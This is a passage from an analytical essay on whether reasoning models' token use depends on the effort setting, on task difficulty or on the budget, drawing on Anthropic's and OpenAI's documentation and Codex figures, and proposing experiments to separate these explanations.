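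Both companies claim that their models adjust to the task at every effort level. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder about complex ones. Anthropic says in a guide on its training site that Claude fits the amount of work to the problem, and that effort raises or lowers this baseline. In the earlier formula T = k × S, changing the effort level would change k, while the task would still determine S.

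This supports the difficulty account, but only as a description of how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI adds that a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens depending on its complexity, but does not give averages for different kinds of task.

The same effort level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic notes that it calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5. This makes comparisons between models at the same named level, such as some of those in OckBench, harder to interpret.

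A tutorial from Anthropic reports token counts for one puzzle, with one run at each of four levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to find every valid order for five talks, following rules such as "one talk must come before another."

| Effort | Output tokens, including thinking | Length of thinking summary |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,043 | None |
| Medium | 794 | None |
| High | 1,150 | 423 characters |
| Extra high | 1,332 | 813 characters |

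A second run at the extra-high level took 1,595 tokens, a difference of 263 from the first. The high and extra-high runs in the table differed by only 182 tokens. With so much variation between runs, we can't draw conclusions about the average effect of each level.

The missing summaries in this example suggest that Claude did no separate thinking at the two lower effort levels. It seems to have worked through the puzzle in its visible answer, which made the low-effort output almost as long as the high-effort one. Thinking tokens apparently rose from zero at low effort to several hundred at extra high, but total output rose by only 28 per cent. A study that counted only thinking tokens would greatly exaggerate how much more text the model wrote at higher effort.

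### Whether high effort makes work expand

According to Anthropic, the effort level may be too high if responses get wordier without getting better, or if the model does more than the user asked for. Another sign is that the model reaches a correct answer, keeps checking and then rejects it, which Caldarella and colleagues call harmful overthinking. Anthropic adds that at lower effort levels, Claude Opus 4.7 keeps to what the user asked for.

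Of the behaviour that providers describe, an agent adding unrequested features or rechecking a finished answer is the closest to Parkinson's idea that work expands to fill the time available. His example was a person who spends all day on a postcard.

The cause is different, however. Parkinson's lady of leisure spends all day on a postcard because she has all day, whereas a user who selects high effort has asked the model to take care. Anthropic describes effort as controlling how thoroughly Claude works, and OpenAI recommends its maximum level for tasks that need "more exploration and verification". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Effort* described the setting more directly as "how eager Claude is about spending tokens". If a model writes more after such a request, it is following an instruction, as the target account predicts, though the instruction contains no number.

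The max level is not simply a neutral allowance. Anthropic describes it as having no constraints on token spending, but says that Claude Fable 5.2 also aims for the best possible result at this level, regardless of cost. According to the company, max costs more than the next level down, often for only a small gain, and can lead Opus 4.7 to overthink on some tasks. Anthropic thus acknowledges that some of the extra tokens are wasted, but this doesn't show that Claude keeps working until it reaches a limit.

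Anthropic's statements about wordiness are also hard to reconcile. Its training guide describes wordier responses as a sign of too much effort, but Anthropic writes elsewhere that changing the effort setting barely affects the length of Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten Opus 5's. The guide may refer to other models, or may include extra work in what it calls the response. Measurements of thinking, tool calls and visible text at each effort level would settle this.

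Researchers could vary the task budget and the effort level independently to test whether Claude uses more tokens because it is allowed to or because it is told to. For tasks that normally take about 50,000 tokens, they might try budgets of 100,000, 400,000 and 1.6 million at both low and high effort, with the same output limit throughout. If token use rose with effort but not with the budget, Claude would be responding to the request for thoroughness. Under Parkinson's law, token use would rise with the budget even at low effort.

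Users can also limit unnecessary work by defining when a task is complete. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends this, along with specifying how the model should check its work, particularly for agents and research. Defining completion makes sense for open-ended tasks, where the model may otherwise have no clear point at which to stop. *Reasoning models* also warns against relying on the effort setting as the main way to fix poor results.

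### OpenAI's figures for Codex

Providers seldom publish data on how many tokens their models use in practice. One exception is OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, which compares GPT-5 with GPT-5-Codex, a version trained for programming. The company sorted its employees' requests by the number of tokens the model generated, including hidden reasoning. In the bottom tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the top tenth, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing code.

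Suppose that GPT-5 averaged 1,000 tokens in the bottom tenth of requests by token use and 20,000 in the top tenth. GPT-5-Codex would then average 63 in the bottom tenth and, if twice the time means twice the tokens, 40,000 in the top tenth. Its top tenth would use about 635 times as many tokens as its bottom tenth, compared with 20 times for GPT-5.

OpenAI presents this as a model that responds quickly to small requests and works longer on complex ones. That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it, because the company sorted the requests by tokens, not difficulty. A model whose output length varied more at random would also use fewer tokens in its bottom tenth and more in its top tenth. Employees may also have given the two models different work. To show that the model uses more tokens on harder requests, OpenAI would have to sort the requests by an independent measure of difficulty,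 such as the human time estimates that Bai and colleagues used for software faults.

The comparison doesn't test Parkinson's law either, because OpenAI doesn't report varying a budget. It does fit the evidence that training strongly affects how much a model writes, though the figures are for models OpenAI has since replaced.

### Commercial interests and independent data

Anthropic and OpenAI bill thinking tokens as output tokens and show customers at most a summary of the thinking. The companies therefore earn more when models think longer, and customers can't read the full thinking to judge how much of it was useful. This is a good reason to want independent evidence for claims that models use only as many tokens as a task needs.

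Longer outputs aren't always in a provider's interest. They take more computing power, and customers may switch to a competitor if answers are slow or expensive. Anthropic acknowledges that higher effort uses up a customer's allowance faster in its consumer apps. Extra tokens within a fixed-price subscription also bring in no extra money. OpenAI promotes GPT-5.6 as needing fewer output tokens, and Anthropic set a lower default effort for Opus 5.5 than for earlier Opus models. A company's statements against its own interest, such as the warning that maximum effort often brings only a small gain, deserve more trust than its general claims of efficiency.

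Anthropic suggests lowering the effort on a strong model before switching to a cheaper one, because the strong model may need fewer attempts to finish a task. This could well be true, since under the smaller budget in the power-electronics study, failed attempts accounted for most of the local model's cost per solved task. But the advice also benefits Anthropic commercially by keeping customers on the more expensive model, and Anthropic supports its reasoning with a hypothetical case and no data.

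Outsiders can collect some of the missing data, because both companies report the number of thinking tokens with each response. A large customer could publish these counts with the type of task, the effort level, any stated budget, the output limit and whether the task succeeded. This would show how much token use varies in ordinary work and how often runs reach a limit.

Ordinary usage records could still give a misleading picture of how models respond to budgets, because customers choose larger budgets for harder tasks. Suppose that customers follow Anthropic's advice and set 1,024 tokens for simple tasks and 16,000 for complex ones. If the simple tasks take 800 tokens and the complex ones 9,000 whatever the budget, the records will show an apparent budget response of

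ln(9,000 / 800) / ln(16,000 / 1,024) ≈ 0.88

although the true response is zero. A provider or large customer could avoid this by assigning budgets at random to similar tasks, with all of the budgets large enough for the work.
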